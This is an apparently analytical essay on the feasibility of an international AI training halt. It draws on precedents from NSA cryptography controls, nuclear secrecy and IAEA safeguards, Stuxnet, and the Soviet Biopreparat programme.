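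Open models are well behind the best closed ones in training computation. Rahman lists Llama 3.1-405B as the largest published model, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a thirteenth of the computation used for Grok 4. Open models are much closer in ability. Chinese companies made both of the top open models that Barnett cites, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4, and Scher and his colleagues placed the nearest Chinese company about six months behind the American leaders. Ho points out that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, and that distillation may have helped. Open models therefore probably trail the best closed ones by months rather than years, though the gap depends on the test.

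Someone evading a halt would save most of the work by starting from an open model. The treaty tries to prevent this by capping further training of such a model at 10²³ FLOP. The Covenant-72B network has already used nearly five times that much computation in its own training run, and Rahman considers further training easier to distribute than pretraining. Improving an open model through reinforcement learning on scattered machines looks like the easiest way around the treaty. How dangerous the result could be would depend mostly on how good open models were when the halt began, so a government that wanted to keep the option of a halt would have reason to care about what companies publish beforehand.

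### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) looks at the same problem from the point of view of a government that doesn't want a halt now but might want one later. He lists fifteen developments that could take that option away and rates how easily governments could undo each one.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Evasion of the checks on chips; the political influence of AI companies; countries' refusal to accept inspections; unwillingness to punish violations |
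| Difficult to reverse | AI chips that nobody has tracked; chip factories spreading to more countries and companies; distributed training; failure of a research ban; society's dependence on AI; war, or more countries becoming AI powers |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better training methods; new approaches and greater use of inference; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of an AI system that can operate on its own |

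Most of the reversible developments are political. A president can agree to inspections that an earlier one refused, and Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. The almost irreversible developments mainly involve knowledge and files, which people can copy. Hardware is in between, because governments could still collect scattered chips, but doing so would be very expensive.

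Barnett gives reasons for worrying about each development but no method for his ratings, so they are best read as one expert's judgement. Some are debatable. For instance, he rates distributed training methods as only difficult to reverse, although people can copy them as easily as any other training method. This may be because governments could respond by limiting the memory of unregistered clusters or by registering smaller ones. He accepts that registering smaller clusters would make the tracking more intrusive.

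These developments also make each other worse. Untracked chips would matter less if distributed training didn't work, and better methods make both more dangerous. A catastrophically dangerous model would force governments to control inference as well as training, which would mean monitoring even small clusters that could run it. If someone had published the model, Barnett thinks that stopping people from using it could become effectively impossible. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do great harm itself, substantially help to build one that would, or be modified to do either. Anthropic's report on its engineers' output suggests that some models may already be close to meeting the second criterion, though writing code faster is a long way from building a dangerous successor.

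Barnett therefore recommends acting early, because nobody can tell in advance how many lost chips would be too many or how capable a model would be too capable. Governments would track existing chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, pay for research on monitoring, and require companies to report their models' abilities. He considers these steps a small burden compared with a halt, and for most people they would be. But one step, limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and having them rent computing from large data centres instead, would directly affect small organisations. A small company might not mind, but a hospital that keeps its own server so that patients' records never leave the building would have to send them elsewhere or do without the computing.

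## The attempt to restrain public cryptography, 1975 to 2000

In the 1970s American officials tried to hold back knowledge, which Barnett rates as one of the hardest losses to reverse. University researchers had begun publishing work on cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, which governments had until then kept largely to themselves. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own, feared that other countries would adopt codes it couldn't break. A cryptographer needs only mathematics and an ordinary computer, so this is the closest precedent for a ban on AI research.

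### A secret discovery in Britain

For most of history, two people who wanted to communicate secretly had to share a secret key that both encrypted and decrypted their messages. Public-key cryptography instead gives each person a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and a private key, which is needed to decrypt those messages.

In RSA, the best-known method, the recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and publishes their product N and another number e. A sender writes the message as a number M, raises it to the power e and sends the remainder after dividing by N. The recipient raises this remainder to a private power d and divides by N, and the new remainder is M. This works if de leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (P − 1)(Q − 1). With P = 3, Q = 11, e = 3 and d = 7, the message 4 becomes 4³ = 64, which leaves 31 after division by 33, and 31⁷ leaves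 4. An eavesdropper who could split N into P and Q could calculate d, but nobody knows a quick way to do that on an ordinary computer when the primes have hundreds of digits.

The general idea of public-key cryptography first came to James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that supplying the armed forces with keys was difficult, but everyone thought secure communication without a shared secret was impossible. Then he read a wartime Bell Telephone report whose unnamed author suggested that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise. The recipient needed no key because he took part in the encryption. Ellis wondered in bed one night whether the same could work for ordinary messages, and within minutes he had a proof that it could. The proof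 relied on look-up tables too large to build, so he still needed a practical method.

In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a colleague of James Ellis at GCHQ, found a practical public-key encryption scheme. It was essentially RSA with the encryption exponent e equal to the modulus N. A couple of months later Malcolm Williamson proposed another scheme, and later a simpler one that lets two people agree on a secret key in public. Both know a small number x and a large number q. One secretly picks a and sends the remainder of xᵃ on division by q, and the other secretly picks b and sends the remainder of xᵇ. Each raises the number they receive to their own secret power and takes the remainder again. Both end up with the remainder of xᵃᵇ, which an eavesdropper can't easily calculate.

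### How long the secret lead lasted

American academics discovered all of this independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT announced RSA in 1977. The dates in the references of Ellis's paper show how far ahead the British were.

| Idea | Secret British report | Open publication | Lead |
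|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

The last figure is too low, because Williamson had the idea long before he wrote it down. But the idea came to him after his first scheme of January 1974, so his lead was less than three years.

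GCHQ published Ellis's history in December 1997, a few days after his death (Schneier, 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*), but released his original 1970 papers only in 2016 (The Aperiodical). Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel (Times Higher Education, *Going to war over prime numbers*). GCHQ therefore kept its work secret for almost 28 years, but researchers elsewhere reached the same idea after little more than six, without a leak.

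Ellis declined to discuss applications, so it is hard to say what Britain gained in those six years. The NSA also knew of the method and regarded it as secret. According to its declassified internal history, the NSA later adopted RSA's use of very large primes for its STU-III secure telephones. Ellis says nobody in the secret groups had anticipated one family of public-key schemes that Hellman and his student Ralph Merkle published, though it turned out to be weak.

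Secrecy also made it harder to restrain others. Hellman had asked the NSA which subjects he should avoid, and its staff would not tell him, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed people on both sides. Naming the subjects would have revealed which ones involved secrets. A government with a secret AI method would face the same problem if it asked outsiders not to look for it.

### Grants, a letter and two secrecy orders

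In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation, which had given Hellman a grant. John Pasta, who ran its mathematics and computing research, thought academic freedom was at stake and refused to give them any control over future grants. The foundation still let the NSA comment on the technical merits of proposals. The agency had read the proposal from Rivest that led to RSA, but his wording was so general that the agency missed the threat and raised no objection. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director that summer, then asked the Office of Naval Research, which had also funded RSA, to consult the agency on all such grants.

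That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published cryptography papers and was planning a symposium at Cornell University. He argued that arms export regulations covered cryptography and that many of the papers would therefore need government approval before publication. Meyer wrote on plain paper and didn't name his employer, but reporters at *Science* magazine found out that he worked for the NSA. According to the NSA's history, he acted on his own initiative.

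Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, told Hellman that publishing was legal, though Meyer evidently disagreed. Schwartz said the university would defend Hellman but could not go to jail for him. He thought a tenured professor could cope better with a long court case than a student could, so Hellman presented the work of his students Merkle and Steve Pohlig while they stood beside him. The symposium passed without incident. *Scientific American* had described RSA that August, and MIT received 7,000 requests for the full report.

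The government had stronger powers over patents. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies have the patent office issue a secrecy order, which withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose its contents. A patent official gave figures for fiscal year 1979 at hearings held in 1980, published as the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981). His office received 107,409 applications that year, showed 4,829 to defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. In 200 of those 243 cases the application already carried classification markings, so the orders mostly covered work that the government had already decided to keep secret. Violating an order could mean two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

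In 1978 civilian cryptographers received secrecy orders too, among them George Davida and Carl Nicolai. Davida, of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had designed a key-generating device partly with a federal grant. Nicolai and three partners had invented the "phasorphone", a voice scrambler for telephones and CB radios that cost about $100. Time reported that the inventors refused the NSA's offers of research contracts and then consulting work.

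The NSA was divided over Nicolai, according to a declassified agency article quoted by a reader in Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*. The directorates for research and for protecting American communications saw no reason for an order. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, wrote that the technique was already so widely known that it was "too late to try to close the door". The directorate that intercepted foreign communications wanted the order, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national security".

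Both secrecy orders failed. The government rescinded the order on Nicolai's invention during what its lawyers called a major media attack, and Davida got his patent. Nicolai's group claimed $2.5 million in damages, but the Army rejected the claim because the patent office had never withheld their patent.

Secrecy orders can last much longer when few people care about the invention. Gerald Ross applied for a patent on a jam-resistant radar in October 1977 and did not receive it until June 2014 (Aftergood 2014, *Invention Secrecy Orders Reach a 20 Year High*). By the end of fiscal year 2024 the government had 6,471 orders in effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Invention Secrecy*. Each order restricts only the inventor who receives it, so others can still have the same idea.

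### Voluntary review

Inman asked a panel of senior NSA staff what to do about public cryptography. Some wanted to do nothing, because any public argument would encourage other countries to buy better codes. Others wanted new laws or voluntary cooperation. Inman first tried for a law, the Cryptologic Information Protection Act. The draft would have created a board that could restrict sensitive work for up to five years, and violations would have carried five years in prison. Congress never seriously considered it. President Carter's administration wanted less Pentagon control over trade and universities, and Carter gave the Commerce Department responsibility for codes that protected unclassified civilian information.

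Inman then tried persuasion. He met sceptical professors at Berkeley, and in January 1979 gave the first public speech by an NSA director, warning of "serious dangers" from uncontrolled publication. The American Council on Education brought the two sides together, and they agreed on a five-member board, with NSA members in the minority, to read papers that authors chose to submit before publication. Davida opposed any controls, but Hellman voted in favour. The board began accepting papers in 1981 and asked for few changes. The NSA also helped Shamir get a secrecy order lifted.

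The arrangement lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it fell apart because uses for cryptography had grown so rapidly. He said that when he became director, the only buyers outside government were drug dealers, and that he had been puzzled that young academics cared about the subject. They explained that businesses would soon need to protect their computers.

### Weaker codes for everyone

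The NSA had more success with the codes that companies used. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked industry for an encryption method that the whole federal government could adopt. IBM offered one, and the NSA worked on it with IBM's engineers. Some NSA staff feared that a good public standard would spread to foreign governments, terrorists and drug traffickers. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was stealing a great deal of information from American telephone calls, so it wanted American companies to have a decent code.

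The NSA settled on a cipher that only a very expensive attack could break. It helped IBM strengthen the cipher against every attack except trying all the keys, then tried to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56, which gives 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys, 256 times fewer than 64 bits. The result became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Critics estimated that a machine to break it would cost about $9 million. In 1979 the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, said publicly that it was "totally false" that the agency had weakened DES. The agency's own history shows that this was at best misleading.

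In 1987 the NSA itself proposed replacing DES with a better method, but banks had invested so much in DES that they asked to keep it. By 1998 banks had made DES the most widely used code in the world. That year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

Export rules weakened other products. Through most of the 1990s, American companies could freely sell mass-market software abroad only if its keys were very short, typically 40 bits, which allows 1/65,536 as many keys as DES. Many therefore made one version for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) describes Microsoft and other companies pressing for permission to sell their best products abroad, over the opposition of the NSA and the FBI. The restrictions did not keep the technology inside the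 United States. The NSA's history cites a 1994 study that counted 1,952 cryptographic products in 33 countries.

### PGP, Clipper and Bernstein

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), free software that let anyone encrypt email with public keys. Copies soon appeared abroad, and federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a later version and rebuilt the program from them.

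In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a cipher designed by the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could get around the police access. The chip checked the access data with a 16-bit checksum, so a user could try about 65,000 false versions until one passed. Companies were free to use other encryption, and the chip had almost no commercial buyers. The government gave up on it within a few years.

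Like Clipper, the hardwired pause would put a government rule into chips. A flaw like the one Blaze found would be hard to repair in millions of installed chips. But Clipper had to compete with free software and other chips, whereas the pause would gradually remove the alternatives.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. A panel of the appeals court agreed in 1999 that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, but the court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Before the rehearing, in January 2000, the government let companies export retail encryption products of any strength to most countries after a single review. Programmers could post open source code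 if they notified the government. The courts never settled how far the First Amendment protects encryption code.

### What the controls delayed

There is little sign that any measure after 1976 kept an important idea out of print for long. Pressure on grants may have had some effect, though, because funding agencies don't have to explain why they reject a proposal. In 1979 the NSA offered to fund Adleman's research in place of the National Science Foundation, and he objected because he feared his work would become classified.

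Encryption took far longer to reach everyday use. In 2014, 37 years after RSA, browsers loaded well under half of all web pages over encrypted connections. WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for about a billion users in 2016, four decades after Diffie and Hellman's paper.

The controls can explain only part of this delay. The export rules changed in 2000, the year the American patent on RSA expired, but most of the web stayed unencrypted for well over a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that outside governments there was plenty of supply but no demand. Hellman added that people who do use strong codes often make mistakes that let an intelligence agency read their messages. The export rules probably also reduced demand, because they made it harder for software companies to build strong encryption into ordinary products.

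The slow uptake of encryption helped the NSA. Foreign governments and companies encrypted less than Inman had feared, so the agency could keep reading much of their traffic. It achieved this mainly by influencing standards and restricting exports, which shaped what people bought, and hardly at all by stopping research.

The restrictions left ordinary users with weaker security. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many websites and browsers back to the short keys of the 1990s, because their software still contained the old code. Inman later changed his mind. After thieves stole parts of the F-35 fighter's design, he told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly strong codes could reach private companies.

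### How far the comparison with AI goes

Anyone with a copy of the RSA paper could write the program without scarce hardware, but someone with a complete recipe for Grok 4 would still need a huge cluster of AI chips to train it. The NSA's failure to stop publication is therefore weak evidence about whether a limit on large training runs would work. But it is a serious reason to doubt MIRI's research ban, and any halt that depends on methods not improving.

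Ideas in AI may be somewhat easier to contain than ideas in cryptography. A mathematician can check RSA on paper, but someone who rediscovered a secret training method might not recognise how good it was without a large test. This advantage would be smallest for methods that need only a few chips.

The leading AI companies publish much less about their methods than Hellman and Rivest did, so a ban would meet less resistance from them than the NSA met from universities. Academics would probably object, as they did in 1977. The NSA's failed bill would have restricted work for at most five years, while the draft treaty sets no time limit. American law treats nuclear weapons data as secret wherever they originate, but a similar rule for AI research would probably raise the question that the Bernstein case left open.

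The NSA could also tolerate leaks, because if a hundred people abroad used PGP, it could still read everyone else's messages. But a single project that found and used a much better method might defeat the purpose of a halt to AI research.

Commercial demand worked against the controls. When they began, hardly anyone outside government wanted encryption, and the voluntary review broke down once businesses did. If AI research were banned, large companies and hundreds of millions of people would already be using AI. Letting them keep their existing models, as MIRI's proposed treaty would, might reduce the pressure to lift the ban.

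## Nuclear and biological weapons: control of materials and secret programmes

An atomic bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a large industrial plant can make, whereas anyone can use a published cipher. Biological weapons are closer to cryptography in this respect, because a few bacteria will multiply in an ordinary fermentation tank. Treaties have restricted both kinds of weapon for more than fifty years, but governments agreed on inspections only for nuclear weapons.

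### The physicists who stopped publishing

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each fission released enough new neutrons to split other nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, wanted his colleagues to stop publishing on the subject before Germany could use their results. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart reconstructs Szilard's campaign from letters and interviews.

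When Szilard first raised the idea with Enrico Fermi of Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" By March their experiments there suggested about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi still disliked secrecy but went along with the majority, and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold their papers. Under Szilard's plan, journals would record when a paper arrived, so that its authors kept the credit, but would print it only when everyone was sure it could do no harm. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

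Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold fission results from publication, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot believed in open science, doubted that every laboratory would keep the pact, and needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. Because of an American news release, his team also wrongly believed that the Washington group had already announced the same discovery. On 22 April 1939 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

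The war changed opinions about publishing fission research. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed a censorship committee in April 1940, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), the official American account of the bomb project. By June, as Germany defeated France, Breit was asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, with no help from the government. The *Physical Review* printed the withheld papers in 1946 (APS News, 2024).

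Some of the withheld results were important. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down and make further fissions more likely. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on it, and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton had worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could fuel a bomb. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Germany spent far less on its project than the United States did, so the German project might have failed anyway.

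Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed that articles on uranium had disappeared from foreign journals and concluded that other countries were building a bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to leading scientists and to Stalin. An encyclopedia entry, *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, cites a senior Soviet official who remembered the letters as an essential reason for starting the Soviet programme, which Stalin approved in September 1942. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw his letter. Soviet spies were also reporting on British and American work. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed the American plutonium design and ended a four-year American monopoly.

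Leading AI companies already publish little about their methods, so a rival would learn less from their silence if they stopped publishing altogether. But a treaty that listed forbidden methods, as MIRI's research ban might have to, would reveal to everyone which ones looked promising.

### Information that is secret from birth

After the war Congress wrote nuclear secrecy into law. The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the materials for them, or the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. A private citizen who works out how a bomb functions has therefore created an official secret, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret". In a brief quoted in the New York Law Journal, government lawyers argued that this applied even to an author's original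 work.

That author was Howard Morland, who had written an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. On 9 March 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily stopped the magazine from printing it. Later that month, his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and many skilled people. But he feared that it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He reasoned that a later court could correct a mistaken ban, while mistakenly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war, which could not be undone.

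One of Warren's own examples shows how hard such facts are to hide. The British physicist G. I. Taylor calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from photographs in *Life* magazine. The energy E of a large explosion depends on the density of the air ρ and on the radius R that the fireball has reached after a time t:

E ≈ ρR⁵/t².

The fireball had a radius of about 140 metres after 0.025 seconds. With an air density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, that gives an energy of about 10¹⁴ joules, equivalent to some 25,000 tonnes of TNT, which is close to modern estimates.

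The ban on Morland's article lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The government dropped its case after other publications printed the secret, according to *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, an entry in an encyclopedia of the First Amendment. Higher courts therefore never decided whether the "born secret" rule can lawfully cover a private person's ideas. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979. Since then North Korea has probably built one, and India claims to have done so. This record fits Warren's remark about industry better than his fear of what the article would do.

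### Three physicists design a bomb

The American government had already tested how much protection secrecy about bomb design gave. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb from public sources alone. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The National Security Archive (2025), which has collected the surviving records of this "Nth Country Experiment", reports that the men could use the laboratory's computers but had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, because the managers worried that a raised eyebrow might give something away.

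The physicists chose implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction, over the simpler design of the Hiroshima bomb, in which a gun fires one piece of uranium into another. They did so partly because implosion gave a more efficient weapon and partly because it was a more interesting problem. By December 1966, after three person-years of work, they had a design that a machine shop could have built. It was too big for a missile but would fit in an aeroplane or a truck. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who helped to run the project, later told them that it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

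The experiment became famous when the government declassified its summary in 2003. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, considers it an official finding that bomb design had essentially no secrets left. That may go a little too far. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also never had to build the device, and Frank thought much of the necessary skill was hard to pass on in writing. But they had an advantage over the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, because they knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

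An appendix to their report estimated what a country would need to make the weapon. Producing fifty kilograms of plutonium, enough for about six bombs, would require a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process uranium and plutonium. These would cost about $60 million to build, and running them would take several hundred people and $10 million a year. Three people had produced the design working part-time. Even so, the Department of Energy still blacks out the list of public sources they used, and the National Security Archive finds it hard to object to extra protection for design information.

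An AI laboratory's knowledge may be similarly hard to control, since a small team could probably reconstruct most of the methods behind a frontier model from published papers.

### Keeping track of uranium and plutonium

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that splits most easily. Power stations typically use uranium with 3% to 5%, and bomb designers prefer about 90%. Centrifuges raise this share by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, and plants pass the gas through thousands of them in turn.

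Engineers measure this effort in separative work units. Making a bomb's worth of uranium, 28 kilograms enriched to 90%, takes about 5,400 units if the starting material is natural uranium. An early Iranian centrifuge did slightly less than one unit a year, so roughly 6,000 of them could do this in a year. But about two thirds of the work is already done in uranium enriched to 4%, so a country with a large stock of power-station fuel has a head start. Under a halt, owners of data centres that were allowed to run existing models would have a similar head start in training.

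Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and put their nuclear material under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. Its inspectors audit the material much as an accountant audits cash:

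unaccounted = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Nuclear material accounts never balance exactly, because nobody can measure liquids, powders and scrap perfectly. At a plant that extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and surprise visits. AI chips would be easier to account for, since they are whole objects with serial numbers.

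### Kennedy's forecast and today's nine

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, a reporter asked President Kennedy about the stalled talks on banning nuclear tests (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (quoted in Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). He later said there could be as many as 25 in the 1970s.

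*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The total has grown by five in 63 years. South Africa also built six bombs but dismantled them.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to control of materials. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, so he had reason to stress the danger. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all gave up weapons programmes, partly because an alliance or American pressure made a bomb seem unnecessary or not worth pursuing. The Nth Country Experiment helps to rule out the explanation that other countries couldn't work out the design. Many could have, but most of them never had the uranium or plutonium.

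The regime is better at stopping new nuclear powers than at disarming the old ones. SIPRI counted 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number available for use had risen by about 130 in a year. In May 2026 the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The treaty exempts the original five nuclear powers from the inspections that other members must accept. MIRI's proposed treaty could not copy that exemption, because the countries it most needs to restrain are the United States and China.

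### Programmes that inspectors missed

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret uranium enrichment programme that involved thousands of people, and some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself. The programme relied mainly on calutrons, machines with huge magnets that the United States had used in the Manhattan Project, then mostly abandoned and declassified.

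Inspectors found the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the United Nations gave them the right to go almost anywhere. A defector gave them information, and one team photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Estimates of how close Iraq had been to a bomb range from months to several years.

Until 1997 the IAEA mainly checked what governments declared. That year it introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information, access to more places, and the right to collect dust samples that may contain traces of undeclared work. About 140 countries have brought it into force, but countries may refuse to sign it.

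In August 2002, an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran had not yet signed the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. It had worked on centrifuges since the mid-1980s, using designs bought from the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. Iran arguably did not have to tell the IAEA about the plant yet, because its safeguards agreement required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But it had also secretly tested centrifuges with uranium, which broke the rules. Western intelligence agencies may have known about Natanz before the announcement, but the IAEA's routine inspections had not found it.

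Both failures involved undeclared sites, which is what Scher fears most for AI.

### Stuxnet

Governments have also tried to slow Iran by sabotage. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially confirmed it. It spread between Windows computers, partly on USB sticks, until it reached the industrial controllers at Natanz. One version sped the centrifuges up from their normal 1,064 turns a second to 1,410 for fifteen minutes, waited about 27 days, and then slowed them almost to a standstill for fifty minutes. The rotors spin close to their breaking strength, so such changes can make them fail.

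The Institute for Science and International Security in Washington estimated that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Observers disagree about the effect:

- Ralph Langner, a German security expert who analysed the code, said in 2010 that it had set Iran back by two years.
- Officials in the Obama administration estimated 18 months to two years, according to a 2012 account in the *New York Times*, which added that other experts were sceptical.
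- Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the delay was small at most, and that the attack may have helped Iran by showing its engineers their weaknesses.

IAEA records are more consistent with the lower estimates of the delay. Iran replaced the broken machines within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. By late 2013 it had installed about twice as many centrifuges as before the attack. The attack may still have stopped Iran from expanding faster, but this can't be determined from the records. Even a two-year delay would be short compared with the decades an AI halt is meant to last. A saboteur trying to hold AI back that long would need many such successes against an opponent who learned from each one.

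Military force can also make a nuclear programme harder to monitor. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, and Iran then restricted inspections. That November the IAEA reported that it could not verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which would be enough for about ten bombs with some further enrichment.

### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

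The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It took effect in March 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspections on its territory, and Western governments did not insist, partly because they thought germs made poor weapons. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

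The Soviet government set up Biopreparat about a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Officially it was a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines, and it did produce them, but its main purpose was to develop biological weapons. Its deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), said that at its height it employed about 30,000 people at some 40 sites, and that the whole programme, including the armed forces and several ministries, employed about 60,000. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of war. Some of this depends heavily on his word, but other defectors and participants have also described a very large programme.

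Biopreparat could hide its weapons work because its equipment also had ordinary uses. The same fermentation tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or for bombs, and natural outbreaks can supply the bacteria. An inspector would have had to judge the purpose of the work, as officials would under a ban on AI research.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a nearby military laboratory, but some independent scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 Meselson led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. On 2 April 1979 most of them had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, directly downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The team estimated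 that less than a gram of spores had escaped.

The first senior witness, Vladimir Pasechnik, directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The Soviet hosts, who included Alibek, denied everything. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. That May, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had already ordered an end to the programme, publicly admitted that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

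The table shows how long the Soviet Union could deny the charge.

| Starting point | Until Pasechnik defected | Until Yeltsin's public admission |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet signature, April 1972 | 17 years 6 months | 20 years 1 month |
| Treaty in force, March 1975 | 14 years 7 months | 17 years 2 months |
| Sverdlovsk outbreak, April 1979 | 10 years 6 months | 13 years 1 month |

Russia agreed in September 1992 to let outsiders visit its biological sites, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, and they never saw the main military laboratories. The US State Department still says that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

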